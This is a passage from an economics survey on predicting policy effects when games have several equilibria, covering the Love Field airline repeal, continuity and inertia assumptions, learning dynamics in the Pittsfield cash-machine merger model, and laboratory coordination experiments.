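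Their model has six players: American, Delta, United, Southwest, a group of medium-sized airlines, and a group of low-cost carriers. They simulated 93 markets out of Love Field with the restriction in place, removed it from the profit formula, and simulated them again. They did this for three versions of the model. One allowed the unobserved parts of the airlines' profits to be correlated, and another treated them as independent. The third left out the airlines' existing presence at each airport, because a large policy change might alter their networks. The table gives their main estimates, in percentage points.

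| | Correlated profits | Independent profits | No airport presence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markets with no airline | −64 | −69 | −62 |
| American | +46 | +30 | +38 |
| Delta | +50 | +38 | +43 |
| United | +15 | +12 | +33 |
| Medium-sized airlines | +50 | +38 | +41 |
| Low-cost carriers | +38 | +85 | +38 |
| Southwest | +47 | +27 | +42 |

The first row is an ordinary prediction, because competition lowers profits in this model and so every equilibrium leaves the same markets empty.

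The other rows are harder to interpret. Ciliberto and Tamer made no assumption about selection, which could differ from market to market, so they could only bound how often each combination of airlines would occur. For each airline, they report the largest increase in the upper bound for any one combination that includes it. Southwest's 47 points mean that some combination that includes Southwest could become that much more common.

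Southwest's total presence could rise by less than this figure, since it is a change in an upper bound. It could also rise by more, because Southwest can enter as part of several combinations of airlines. The figures for Delta and the medium-sized airlines are identical in the first two columns, probably because they come from one combination that includes both.

Ciliberto and Tamer worried that the method might overestimate the effects and described the results as short-run predictions. They found some early support after the partial repeal in 2006, when Southwest began selling one-stop and connecting trips from Love Field to 43 cities beyond the area the law had allowed.

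Canen and Song returned to the case with their own method. Removing the restriction fits their requirements because it is public and enters the profit formula as a recorded condition. The method reweights unrestricted markets to resemble those at Love Field and calculates how often each airline serves them. This gives one number per airline, which is much easier to prove wrong than the largest change in a set of upper bounds. They compared the two sets of predictions with actual entry in 81 Love Field markets in 2015, and their method's prediction for Delta was wrong.

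In the version with correlated profits, Ciliberto and Tamer report a frequency of 92 percent for multiple equilibria that differ in *which* airlines enter, and 35 percent for those that differ in *how many* enter. A forecast for a single airline therefore relies heavily on the selection rule staying the same, and if the forecast is wrong, a change in that rule could be the reason.

But other things changed too. Delta merged with Northwest in 2008, which altered its network and the list of competitors. American agreed in 2013 to give up its two gates at Love Field to settle an antitrust case over its merger with US Airways, so it could not have expanded there in 2014, however profitable that would have been. The 2006 law that phased out the restriction also limited the airport to 20 gates, most of which Southwest held. Neither forecast accounted for all these changes. Setting the restriction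 to zero in a profit formula describes a repeal that leaves airlines free to enter, but after the actual repeal they had to compete for a handful of gates.

The episode is also closer to one observation than to 81, because the markets share an airport, a law and a set of airlines. A gate that Delta gains or loses can affect dozens of them at once. The predictions for different airlines are not independent either, since one airline's entry discourages the others. Even a correct forecast would not show that the selection rule stayed the same, because an airline that finds a route profitable whatever its rivals do will enter it under any rule. To learn how often the rule stays the same, economists would need many such policies, preferably ones that affected different markets at different times.

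### How wrong the forecast is when selection changes

Canen and Song also simulated markets in which the policy changes the selection rule. The probabilities of two equilibria start at 50/50 and move to 70/30, 10/90 or 100/0.

If the selection rule changes after the policy, the size of the forecast error depends on how many markets have several equilibria. In the subsidized towns from the section on bounds, firm 2 enters for certain in 30 percent of towns, firm 1 alone enters in 45 percent, and the remaining 25 percent are contested. If the two firms split the contested towns equally in the old data, and we assume they still do, the forecast for firm 2's entry rate is 42.5 percent.

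| Split of contested towns after the policy (firm 1 / firm 2) | Firm 2's actual entry rate | Error in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 42.5% | 0 |
| 70/30 | 37.5% | 5 points too high |
| 10/90 | 52.5% | 10 points too low |
| 100/0 | 30% | 12.5 points too high |

The error is the contested share times the change in firm 2's chance of getting a contested town. A complete reversal of custom causes an error of only 12.5 percentage points here, because 75 percent of towns have a unique equilibrium. If all towns were contested, the same reversal would cause an error of 50 points.

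An analyst who has estimated the payoffs can do this calculation before the policy starts. The analyst solves the game to find the contested share, then works out how far selection would have to shift to reverse a decision. If an official will support the subsidy as long as firm 2 enters at least 35 percent of the towns, firm 2's share of the contested towns would have to fall from 50 percent to below 20 percent for the official to withdraw support. A similar concern motivates Canen and Song's work on payoff values whose predictions are less sensitive to selection, which a later section discusses.

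### Does an unchanged game mean unchanged selection?

Canen and Song defend invariance of the selection rule by considering what could make it fail. Two markets at the same payoff state, one before the policy and one after, have the same players, actions, payoffs and equilibria, so if the players choose differently, the cause must be outside the game. An analyst who expects selection to change should be able to name that cause.

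This seems right as far as it goes, and it usefully requires skeptics to explain why the selection rule would change. But even before the policy, something other than payoffs selected the equilibrium. In a contested town, custom, history or an expectation that the two firms share decides which of them has the market. The selection rule may therefore change if the policy affects any of these, and policies often do.

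If a minister announces a subsidy for firm 2 by name, and this leads firm 1 to stay out, the announcement has changed the selection rule. An analyst could keep the invariance assumption true by counting the announcement as part of the payoff state, but the assumption would then be useless for prediction, because no market in the old data has had the announcement.

American and Southwest negotiated the terms of the repeal at Love Field with the two cities and the larger Dallas/Fort Worth airport, and then had eight years to prepare for the end of the restriction. Each airline had ample opportunity to learn what the other planned. An unchanged selection rule is more believable after a small change in a fuel tax that applies to every carrier, or after gradual population growth, which no one announces and which favors no firm.

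If a policy has already reached some markets, the analyst can test the assumption by comparing them with markets that had the same conditions all along. In the fee example, suppose the government first removes the fee in 50 of the 300 towns. The assumption implies that firm 2 will serve about 30 of them, the same 60 percent as in towns that never had the fee. If it serves only 15, either selection depends on how a town came to have no fee, or the two groups differ in some way the analyst has missed. Laboratory experiments, which a later section covers, can rule out the second explanation because the experimenter sets the payoffs.

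History can cause a result like this even without an announcement. Firm 1 serves 70 percent of the towns that have the fee, and abolishing the fee does not make firm 1 leave, since "only firm 1 enters" is still an equilibrium. If established firms stay wherever they can, firm 2 will still serve 30 percent of the 300 converted towns, and its overall share will stay at 42 percent instead of rising to 51. Firm 2's 60 percent share in towns that never had the fee may be the result of many years in which it had better chances to arrive first. Invariance could then correctly predict outcomes in the converted towns after a few decades of entry and exit, but be badly wrong about next year. For next year, an analyst may do better to start from each town's current equilibrium and assume that play changes smoothly with payoffs, which is called continuity of selection.

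## Starting from the observed equilibrium: continuity and learning

Aguirregabiria circulated a general forecasting method in 2009 and published it in 2012. The method assumes continuity of selection, meaning that play does not jump between equilibria as payoffs change. An analyst using it does not need to know why the market reached its current equilibrium or to list the equilibria of the changed game.

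Aguirregabiria objects to assuming an equilibrium selection rule instead, because an analyst who believed the rule would already have used it to estimate the payoffs more precisely.

### The first-order step

Suppose a street has many similar shops, each deciding whether to open in the evening. If a shop expects a share *P* of the shops to open, it gains *a* + 6*P* from opening, plus a random amount that only it sees. With the usual logistic distribution for that amount, an equilibrium is a share that satisfies

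$$P=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-(a+6P))}$$

The right-hand side is the share of shops that want to open when all of them expect *P*. In general, an equilibrium is a solution of *P* = Ψ(*θ*, *P*), where *θ* is the list of payoff parameters, *P* is the list of choice probabilities, and Ψ gives the players' best responses to those probabilities. This form covers many models with private information or random choice, but not games like the first entry game, where pure strategies jump from one action to another.

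Let *P*(*θ*) be the equilibrium that the market actually plays. It solves the equation at every *θ*, so we can differentiate both sides:

$$\frac{dP}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial\Psi}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial\Psi}{\partial P}\,\frac{dP}{d\theta}
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
\frac{dP}{d\theta}=\Big(I-\frac{\partial\Psi}{\partial P}\Big)^{-1}\frac{\partial\Psi}{\partial\theta}$$

*I* is the identity matrix, ∂Ψ/∂*θ* is the direct effect of the payoff change, and the inverse adds the players' reactions to one another. The analyst can calculate the right-hand side from the estimated payoffs and the observed equilibrium. To forecast the new *P*, the analyst multiplies this derivative by the change in *θ* and adds the result to the old *P*. The forecast error grows roughly with the square of the change in *θ*.

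For the shops, the formula becomes

$$\frac{dP}{da}=\frac{P(1-P)}{1-6P(1-P)}$$

At *a* = −3 the equilibria are about 0.07, 0.50 and 0.93. Suppose the records show 93 percent of shops open, and the city introduces a tax of 0.3 on opening late, which lowers *a* to −3.3. The tax directly reduces the share of open shops by 0.066 per unit, and the shops' reactions increase this effect to 0.108. The forecast share is therefore about 0.03 lower, at 0.90. The actual high equilibrium with the tax is 0.88.

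To remove the error, the analyst puts the first-order forecast into the right-hand side of the equilibrium equation, then puts the result back in, and repeats. The values fall from 0.897 to 0.889, 0.884, 0.881 and so on, approaching 0.876. Each round removes about a third of the remaining error. This works if the new equilibrium is stable and the first-order forecast is close enough to it.

The method would have failed if the records had shown the middle equilibrium, where half the shops open. The formula would have predicted that the tax raises the share of shops that open to 0.65, close to the new middle equilibrium of 0.66. But repeated best responses starting from 0.65 move away from that equilibrium, down to 0.05.

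### Two shortcuts that can jump

An analyst might instead find all the new equilibria and pick the one nearest the old equilibrium, or skip the first-order step and iterate from the old equilibrium. Both shortcuts give the right answer for the tax of 0.3, but Aguirregabiria shows that either can violate continuity in other cases.

A shop's gain is *s*(*P* − *c*), where *P* is the share of shops that are open, *c* is the share at which the shop breaks even, and *s* measures how strongly it responds to the others. With the tax of 0.3, *s* is 6 and *c* is 0.55. If a redevelopment then raises *s* to 15 and *c* to 0.75, the new equilibria are almost 0, 0.888 and 0.957. If *s* and *c* rise together at steady rates, the high equilibrium exists throughout and ends at 0.957, which is the prediction under continuity.

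The equilibrium nearest to the old one, 0.876, is 0.888, but this is the new middle equilibrium, so an analyst who picks it has switched to a different type of equilibrium. Iterating from 0.876 is worse. The middle equilibrium separates starting points that lead to the low equilibrium from those that lead to the high one, and 0.876 is just below it, so the iterations fall almost to 0.

The first-order step overshoots to 1.41, which is not a valid probability. But 1.41 is on the correct side of the boundary between the basins of attraction, and iterating from there reaches 0.957.

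The example also shows that two analysts who agree on every payoff can reach opposite forecasts with this method if they write the formula for the gain differently. The analyst could have written the same gain as *a* + *bP*, with *a* falling from −3.3 to −11.25 and *b* rising from 6 to 15. The games before and after the redevelopment are identical to those above, but if *a* and *b* change at steady rates, the high equilibrium disappears partway through and reappears before the end. The first-order step now gives 0.86, and iterating from there leads almost to 0.

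For a large change, it is safer to work out the order in which the changes will reach the shops and follow the equilibrium along that route in small steps. This applies the path-following methods described earlier, starting from the observed equilibrium.

### When the observed equilibrium disappears

Continuity also requires that the observed type of equilibrium still exist under the policy, as Aguirregabiria acknowledges. For the shops, it no longer exists when the tax is large enough.

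| Tax | Equilibria | First-order forecast from 0.93 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07, 0.50, 0.93 | – |
| 0.1 | 0.06, 0.55, 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 0.3 | 0.05, 0.66, 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 0.4 | 0.04, 0.75, 0.82 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.88 |

As the tax rises, the high and middle equilibria approach each other. They meet at a share of about 0.79, when *a* is about −3.41. If *a* falls further, only the low equilibrium remains. Most of the shops stay open at a tax of 0.4, but nearly all of them close at 0.5, a drop that the first-order forecast does not predict.

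An analyst can get some warning from the formula's denominator, which falls from 0.61 without the tax to 0.35 at a tax of 0.3 and reaches zero where the two equilibria meet. An analyst who sees it shrinking should take smaller steps.

Iterating at the new payoffs would also reveal the collapse, but only if the program runs long enough. At a tax of 0.42, just past the meeting point, the iterations slow to steps of less than 0.001 near a share of 0.8. A program that stops when steps are that small will report an equilibrium that does not exist.

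Now suppose the city repeals the tax of 0.5 because the street is empty. The equilibrium at 0.93 exists again, but the share of shops is at 0.04, and the equilibrium that continues from there is 0.07. To bring the shops back, the city would have to pay a subsidy of more than about 0.41, which would eliminate the low equilibrium. It could then withdraw the subsidy, and the share would settle at 0.93.

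With no tax and no subsidy, the street can therefore have 93 or 7 percent of its shops open, depending on its past. Aguirregabiria's continuity assumption treats the equilibrium played as a function of the payoffs alone, and no such function can give both 93 and 7 percent at the same payoffs. The assumption can hold for taxes up to 0.41 but not for a tax of 0.5 and its repeal. The next section covers laboratory evidence on whether a group's past affects which equilibrium it plays.

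### Inertia as a selection rule

In *Changing the Game*, Eshaghi Gordji, Abounoori and Berahman (2026) assume a cruder form of persistence, which they call status-quo inertia, in which players stay in the old equilibrium if it is still a Nash equilibrium after the policy.

A coordination game illustrates the effect of inertia. Two firms each choose an old or a new standard. Each earns 3 if both use the old one and 5 if both use the new one. If they differ, the firm with the new standard earns 1 and the other earns 0. Both start with the old standard. A firm that switched alone would fall from 3 to 1, so under inertia both keep the old standard unless a subsidy for the new one exceeds 2. With a subsidy above 2, both switch and, under the same assumption, keep the new standard after the subsidy ends.

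Eshaghi Gordji and colleagues conclude that taxes, subsidies and new options often fail because they leave the old equilibrium intact, while banning or replacing an old option can eliminate it. They cite Windows Phone, which gave people another option but did not weaken the dominance of the two established systems. The payment service Zelle is a partial exception, because it came inside banking apps that people already used.

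Their propositions follow almost directly from the definition of inertia, so the argument depends on whether inertia holds, and they present their cases as illustrations rather than tests of it. Inertia also does not determine which equilibrium players move to once the old one is gone, so a ban that removes the old equilibrium and leaves several others requires another selection rule.

In the entry game, inertia and continuity both predict that firm 1 keeps its towns as long as "only firm 1 enters" remains an equilibrium. For the shops, continuity still gives a prediction, but strict inertia does not, because 0.93 is no longer an exact equilibrium after even a tiny tax.

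Neither assumption allows for a change in expectations, such as a minister's announcement might cause.

### Simulating how players adjust

Another approach is to model how players react day by day after the policy takes effect and see where they end up. Under best-response dynamics, each player responds to what the others did last time. Under fictitious play, each player responds to everything the others have done so far, as if their next move were a random draw from that record.

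If the shops respond each night to the share that opened the night before, their behavior follows the iterations described above. Under the tax of 0.5, the share falls slowly at first. After 14 nights it is still 58 percent, and it recovers if the city repeals the tax then. After 16 nights it is 38 percent, which is below the 50 percent threshold at the old payoffs, so it does not recover even if the city repeals the tax. If the shops responded instead to the average share over the past hundred nights, it would take much longer to fall that far. Continuity and inertia do not account for time, so they cannot be used to distinguish the effects of a two-week tax from those of a permanent one.

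Simulated adjustment can also give a different prediction from continuity when the equilibrium survives. If the redevelopment happens overnight and shops respond to the previous night's 88 percent, they follow the iterations from the old equilibrium, and nearly all close. If it happens in small stages, with time to settle after each, the share ends at 96 percent. Iterating from the old equilibrium is therefore a poor way to apply continuity, but it may predict the effects of a sudden change well.

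### Cash machines in Pittsfield

Lee and Pakes compared learning rules in a model of banks choosing how many cash machines to run outside their branches in Pittsfield, Massachusetts. They took the payoffs from earlier estimates by Joy Ishii, then supposed that two of the eight banks merged while the cost of running a machine changed unexpectedly.

After the merger, the seven remaining banks start with 9, 0, 3, 1, 0, 0 and 1 machines. There are 170,544 ways to distribute up to 15 machines among them. Lee and Pakes checked every distribution at four levels of extra cost per machine and found at most three equilibria at each level.

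They then simulated the adjustment from the starting allocation. The extra cost varied randomly between banks and periods, and each bank estimated its average from what it had paid since the merger. They ran best-response dynamics 1,000 times and fictitious play 100 times for each case, stopping each run when the allocation had stayed the same for 50 rounds.

The last two columns of the table show the percentage of runs that ended in each equilibrium. The three figures are for high, medium and low noise, where the standard deviation of the extra cost was 100, 50 or 25 percent of its average. When the average was zero, the standard deviations were the same as for an average of $20,000.

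| Average extra cost | Machines at each bank | Total | Best response | Fictitious play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 4, 0, 4, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 10 | 89 / 87 / 82 | 47 / 41 / 41 |
| | 5, 0, 3, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 10 | 10 / 10 / 13 | 34 / 44 / 30 |
| | 5, 0, 3, 0, 1, 1, 2 | 12 | 1 / 3 / 6 | 15 / 15 / 29 |
| $15,000 | 4, 0, 4, 0, 0, 1, 2 | 11 | 27 / 14 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| | 4, 0, 4, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 11 | 40 / 21 / 2 | 10 / 1 / 0 |
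| | 5, 0, 3, 0, 1, 1, 2 | 12 | 33 / 65 / 97 | 90 / 99 / 100 |
| $10,000 | 4, 0, 4, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 11 | 4 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| | 5, 0, 3, 0, 1, 1, 2 | 12 | 94 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| None | 5, 0, 3, 0, 1, 1, 2 | 12 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |

Much of the forecast does not depend on learning. In every equilibrium the first bank cuts its nine machines to four or five, and the total falls from 14 to between 10 and 12. At any given cost, each bank's number of machines differs by at most one between equilibria.

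Which equilibrium a run reaches depends heavily on the learning rule. With an extra cost of $15,000 and high noise, the 12-machine equilibrium occurs in 33 percent of runs under best response and 90 percent under fictitious play. With low noise, the two rules give similar results at this cost but not at $20,000, where one equilibrium occurs in 82 percent of runs under best response and 41 percent under fictitious play. About 2 percent of the best-response runs with a cost of $10,000 and high noise never settle, because two banks keep adding and dropping a machine in turn.

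Fictitious play tended to end with more machines, partly because it gives more weight to the early rounds, when there were 14. But Lee and Pakes found a weaker version of the same tendency when they started with fewer. Averaged over the runs, the totals under the two rules never differ by more than about 0.6 of a machine. An official who cares about access to cash in the whole town could therefore ignore the choice of rule, but a bank deciding whether to install its only machine would have to consider it.

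Other markets may have more equilibria. The Pittsfield banks differ in their branches and services, and Lee and Pakes held these differences fixed. If the banks were identical and the first allocation in the table were an equilibrium, every rearrangement of its numbers among the banks would also be an equilibrium, so there would be at least 210. The merger was hypothetical, so nobody can check which learning rule would have predicted its outcome best.

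### Mergers and closures with new products

Later studies have used learning to select equilibria in larger problems. Pakes's *Lessons From Empirical Work on Market Dynamics* describes two in which firms could change their products as well as their prices. Chris Nosko studied Intel's introduction of a much faster computer chip in 2006, and Thomas Wollmann studied what would have happened without the 2009 bailout of the truck makers GM and Chrysler. Letting firms change their products created many possible equilibria. Past conditions ruled out many of them, and both studies used a form of reinforcement learning to choose among the rest.

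According to Pakes, closing the truck divisions of GM and Chrysler would have reduced welfare by 11 percent if their rivals had changed only their prices, but by less than 1 percent if the rivals had also changed their trucks. Rivals can change their trucks quickly because different cabs fit different trailers. *Trucks without Bailouts* (Wollmann 2018) reports that the entry and exit of products would have reduced the rise in markups and the fall in output by up to three quarters. An analyst who kept the product range fixed to avoid multiple equilibria would have badly overstated the harm.

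### Choosing a learning rule

Learning rules appeal to economists because they rest on assumptions about how firms behave, and because they describe the transition as well as where it ends. Borkovsky, Ellickson and colleagues (2014) make both points in *Multiplicity of Equilibria and Information Structures in Empirical Games*. But sounding plausible is not enough to justify a rule, because the rules' predictions differed so much in Pittsfield.

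Field evidence on how firms learn is scarce. *Just Starting Out* (Doraszelski, Lewis and Pakes, 2018) follows a new market in Britain for frequency response, a service that helps keep the electricity grid stable. The firms began with little idea of demand or of how their rivals would bid. Over six years, prices settled at a point consistent with equilibrium. Until then, models of fictitious play and adaptive learning predicted the firms' behavior better than an equilibrium model did. According to the working-paper version, prices later adjusted quite quickly to further changes in the market.

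This supports using learning models for the first years after a policy. It gives weaker support for using them to choose among equilibria, because a rule can predict next month's prices well and still lead to the wrong equilibrium as small errors accumulate. A better test would be to take several similar markets that settled on different equilibria and check whether the rule predicts which equilibrium each market reached.

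Borkovsky and colleagues suggest estimating a general model, experience-weighted attraction, that contains several common learning rules as special cases. Researchers can then see which rule best fits the data. One difficulty is that such models have mostly been applied to games with known, fixed payoffs, whereas firms face changing costs and demand.

In some games, whether play settles depends less on the choice of learning rule. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that best-response dynamics and fictitious play both reach a Nash equilibrium in potential games, in which a single function tracks every player's gain from changing its action. But they may reach different equilibria, and in other games learning may never settle at a Nash equilibrium. An analyst can at least run several rules from the current state of the market and report where their predictions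 differ.

Some learning rules eventually make the starting point irrelevant. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) studies algorithms that respond to beliefs about their rivals and regularly test those beliefs against what the rivals do. An algorithm replaces a belief that fails the test. It occasionally experiments by replacing one that passes, but less often when its payoff is high. The player with the lowest payoff is therefore the most likely to disturb the current outcome. Wang and Wu prove that when experiments and testing errors become rare, the players spend nearly all their time in approximate equilibria that maximize the lowest payoff. Changing how strongly each player's payoff affects how often it experiments changes which equilibrium they reach.

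In the game with two standards, players using these algorithms would end up with the new standard and earn 5 each, even if they started with the old one. Under status-quo inertia, they would keep the old standard and earn 3 each forever. Both forecasts could be right over different periods, because players take longer to leave the old standard when they experiment less often. Pakes suggests using learning models for the transition and equilibrium conditions for the long run. The transition may be all that matters for a policy that an official will review in three years.

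## Experiments on whether play carries over to a changed game

When a forecast from field data fails, the analyst can rarely tell whether the selection assumption or the payoff estimates were wrong. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the payoffs, changes them, and observes how the same people play. Most of these experiments use two games in which all the players prefer the same equilibrium but may not reach it.

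### Two coordination games

The stag hunt is named after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a hare alone. In this version, each player can play safe and earn 200, or take a risk that pays 370 if the other player also takes it and nothing otherwise.

| | Other plays safe | Other takes the risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Play safe** | 200, 200 | 200, 0 |
| **Take the risk** | 0, 200 | 370, 370 |

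Both players playing safe is an equilibrium, and so is both taking the risk. Payoff dominance selects the equilibrium that is better for everyone, here the one where both take the risk. Risk dominance selects the action that does better against a partner who is equally likely to choose either action. Against such a partner, taking the risk earns 185 on average and playing safe earns 200, so risk dominance selects playing safe. If playing safe earned less than 185, both rules would select taking the risk.

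John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten made payoff dominance an axiom of rational play in their 1988 theory of equilibrium selection. According to *Strong Stackelberg reasoning in symmetric games*, Harsanyi dropped the axiom in 1995 after thinking further about the stag hunt.

The minimum-effort game resembles an assembly line that runs at the speed of its slowest worker. Everyone pays for their own effort, but the benefit depends on the lowest effort in the group. These are one player's payoffs in dollars in a group of four:

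| | All three others choose high effort | At least one other chooses low effort |
|---|---|---|
| **High effort** | 3.00 | −1.50 |
| **Low effort** | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Everyone choosing high effort is an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing low effort. A player who chooses high effort gains 2.25 if all three others do too and loses 2.25 otherwise, so she has reason to choose it only if she thinks it more likely than not that all three will. If the others decide independently, this means each must choose high effort with a probability of more than about 79 percent.

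### Costs that rise and fall

Romero (2011), in *The Effect of Hysteresis on Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, had 32 groups of four students play this game for 60 rounds while the cost of effort gradually changed. The table above gives the payoffs at a cost of 0.5. Both high-effort and low-effort equilibria exist at any cost between 0 and 1. Below 0, only high effort is an equilibrium, and above 1, only low effort is.

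Half the groups started at a cost of −0.05, went up to 1.05 and came back. The other half started at 1.05 and did the reverse. Every group therefore played at a cost of 0.5 twice, for three rounds each time. Continuity of selection assumes that play does not jump to another equilibrium while the current one still exists, so it gives a definite prediction for each occasion.

| Starting cost | Occasion | Rounds in which the whole group chose high effort | Continuity predicts |
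|---|---|---|---|
| Low | First, cost rising | 85% | 100% |
| Low | Second, cost falling | 56% | 0% |
| High | First, cost falling | 13% | 0% |
| High | Second, cost rising | 69% | 100% |

Payoff dominance predicts 100 percent in every row, and any other rule that uses only current payoffs must also predict the same figure in all four. Invariance of selection does no better, since an analyst who used the first set of groups' behavior at a cost of 0.5 to forecast the second set's would have predicted 85 percent, and the actual figure was 13 percent. The assumption would hold if a group's history counted as part of its circumstances, but an analyst could then apply it only with a record of that history.

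Continuity predicts the right direction within each set of groups, and it is nearly right on the first occasions. Its large error is in the second row, where the groups had passed through costs above 1, at which only low effort is an equilibrium. Continuity predicts that they would stay at low effort until the cost fell below 0, but they were back at high effort more than half the time. They may have remembered that high effort had worked before. Even at a cost of 0.99, 42 of 64 subjects had still chosen high effort, which could earn them 6 cents instead of 2 but would lose them $4.44 if anyone in the group chose low.

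### Bonuses that rise and are later cut

In Romero's experiment the cost went far enough to remove one of the equilibria. Brandts and Cooper (2004), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, studied changes that leave every equilibrium in place. They formed 58 "firms" of four students in Barcelona and Cleveland. In each of 30 rounds, an employee chose an effort of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 and earned

200 − 5 × own effort + bonus rate × lowest effort in the firm.

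At every bonus rate in the experiment, from 6 to 14, it is an equilibrium for all four employees to choose the same effort, whatever that effort is. The rate was 6 for the first ten rounds. At that rate, an employee who raised effort from 0 to 10 would gain 10 if the other three did the same and lose 50 if any of them stayed at 0. By round 10, the lowest effort was 0 in 45 of the 58 firms.

Brandts and Cooper then raised the rate to 8, 10 or 14 in 48 firms. In 33 of them, the lowest effort was higher in round 20 than in round 10, although continuity and status-quo inertia both predict no change because zero effort is still an equilibrium. In the other ten firms, where the experimenters stopped play and announced an unchanged rate, individual employees tried harder for a few rounds and then gave up, and the lowest effort stayed flat.

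The size of the increase made no visible difference. A rate of 14 should have worked best on risk grounds, because it cuts the confidence an employee needs in each colleague from 94 percent to about 71 percent. Of the firms that had been at zero, 7 of 24 reached full effort by all employees with a rate of 14, compared with 8 of 14 with the smaller increases. Brandts and Cooper conclude that the increase mainly gave everyone an occasion to try at the same time. The minister's announcement in the entry game had much the same effect, but here an announcement without money behind it was not enough.

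In round 21 they cut the rate from 14 back to 6 in ten firms. Eight of these firms had risen above zero effort, and continuity predicts that all eight would stay where they were. Four kept their effort level or returned to it after a dip, and the other four settled at a lower one. Past success was thus harder to undo than past failure. None of the selection assumptions discussed so far predicts this difference.

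Simulating learning would not have predicted the strong response to the higher bonus either. Brandts and Cooper fitted experience-weighted attraction (the general learning model from the previous section), a version of it with forward-looking players, and a model of random errors, and none reproduced that response. In the simulations, employees who did not react at once brought their firms back to zero, whereas real employees who hesitated often followed their colleagues a few rounds later.

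### Precedents from another game

A policy often puts players in a new game that resembles one they know. Whether they keep their old convention seems to depend on what the two games have in common.

John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil (1991) had groups of players repeatedly choose numbers from 1 to 7, with payoffs that fell with distance from the group's median. The median of the first round became the lasting outcome, as Duffy and Fehr (2017) recount in *Equilibrium selection in similar repeated games*. But *Coordination and Transfer* (Cooper and Van Huyck, 2017) reports little sign that groups carried this precedent into another version of the game.

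In *Strategic similarity and emergent conventions*, Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio (2000) had subjects play a long series of stag hunts. They changed the payoffs every round and shuffled the positions of the two actions, so that it was hard to copy an old action and only a general principle could carry over. At the time, most researchers expected stag hunts to settle on the risk-dominant equilibrium.

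Cooper and Van Huyck repeated the experiment with 12 groups of eight students and 75 rounds. They counted a group as having a convention if at least 80 percent of its choices in the last 15 rounds fitted one rule. Eight groups settled on payoff dominance and none on risk dominance, although the two rules implied different choices in 8 of those 15 games. This is the best laboratory support for a fixed rule, since the groups applied it to payoffs they had not seen. However, the students started out close to the rule, with between 75 and 93 percent of choices in the first 15 rounds already fitting payoff dominance.

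The two economists had bet $5 on whether such a convention would survive a move to the minimum-effort game, and Van Huyck thought it would. Two groups of eight learned to take the risk in the stag hunts, then moved to an eight-person minimum-effort game, where effort soon collapsed. If each person follows the convention with a probability of 80 percent, that is also the chance that a player's one partner in a stag hunt follows it, but the chance that all seven other players in the minimum-effort game follow it is only 21 percent. In a later experiment with games in which one low choice does less damage, groups with stag-hunt experience chose higher numbers than groups without it.

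Devetag (2001), in *Precedent Transfer in Coordination Games*, got much stronger results by starting with a game that was easier to coordinate on and looked similar to the second one. In her "critical mass" game, seven players each choose a number from 1 to 7, and a number pays only if at least that many people choose it. Twelve groups played this game and then the minimum-effort game with the same seven numbers. For half of these groups, the critical mass game included an extra reward for each additional person who joined. Eleven other groups played the minimum-effort game first.

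Seven of the twelve experienced groups reached the best equilibrium of the minimum-effort game at some point, and none of the eleven inexperienced groups did. Among the experienced groups, six of the seven that had reached the best equilibrium in the first game did so again in the second, compared with one of the five that had not. This difference may partly reflect who was in the groups, but the comparison between experienced and inexperienced groups does not have this problem.

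Bad precedents had less consistent effects. Among groups that had done poorly in the minimum-effort game, four of five quickly reached the best equilibrium of the basic critical mass game, but only one of six did so in the version with the extra reward.

Duffy and Fehr changed only one payoff between games, yet precedents mostly failed to carry over. Two players earned 20 each if both cooperated and 10 each if neither did. A lone cooperator earned 0, and the partner earned *T*. The game is a stag hunt when *T* is 10 or 15 and a prisoner's dilemma when *T* is 25 or 30. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more in any single round by not cooperating. Students in groups of ten played with random anonymous partners, and a die roll after each round ended the game with probability 1/6. With this much repetition, full cooperation can be an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma too.

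Groups often learned to cooperate in the stag hunt, but no group kept up full cooperation after the switch to the prisoner's dilemma. Failure to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma usually did not carry over to the stag hunt. Cooperation was more common in the stag hunt whichever game came first, so current payoffs mattered more than past play. This result is closer to invariance than anything in Romero's data. The random partners may help explain the difference, because a player who cooperates with one stranger learns little about the next, whereas Romero's groups stayed together for all 60 rounds.

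### Groups that grow

Adding players changes the set of equilibria, so invariance implies nothing about the result, and adding even one person is too large a step for continuity to apply. *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber 2006) studied this case using a minimum-effort game with seven effort levels. Each player earned 90 cents if everyone chose 7 and 30 cents if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 lost 30 cents if anyone in the group chose 1.

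Group size strongly affects play in this game. In earlier experiments that Weber collected, both players chose 7 in 86 percent of pairs by the fifth round, while at least one person chose 1 in every group of eight or more. A rule of payoff dominance predicts 7 at every group size, so it predicts play well in pairs but badly in large groups.

Weber started with pairs and added people, nearly always one at a time, until each group had 12. In nine sessions the newcomers had seen all the earlier results, and everyone knew this. In three others, the newcomers had waited in another room. Five further groups had 12 members from the start.

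| | Sessions | Lowest effort in the first round with 12 players |
|---|---|---|
| Grown, newcomers informed | 9 | 7, 7, 7, 5, 4, 3, 1, 1, 1 |
| Grown, newcomers uninformed | 3 | 1, 1, 1 |

The lowest effort fell to 1 in all five groups that started with 12 players. Slow growth therefore preserved the best equilibrium in a third of the sessions with informed newcomers, and an outcome better than the worst equilibrium in another third. The statistical evidence is modest because there were so few sessions. When Weber counted each session as one observation, the difference between the informed groups and the groups that started with 12 was significant only at the 10 percent level.

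An analyst forecasting the effect of a new entrant would want to know what the entrant has seen of the market, which is not part of any payoff formula. One of Weber's groups developed a convention about growth, in which members came to expect the lowest effort to fall by one whenever somebody joined. Several members lowered their choices in advance, which caused the drop.

### Predicting play in games that nobody has seen

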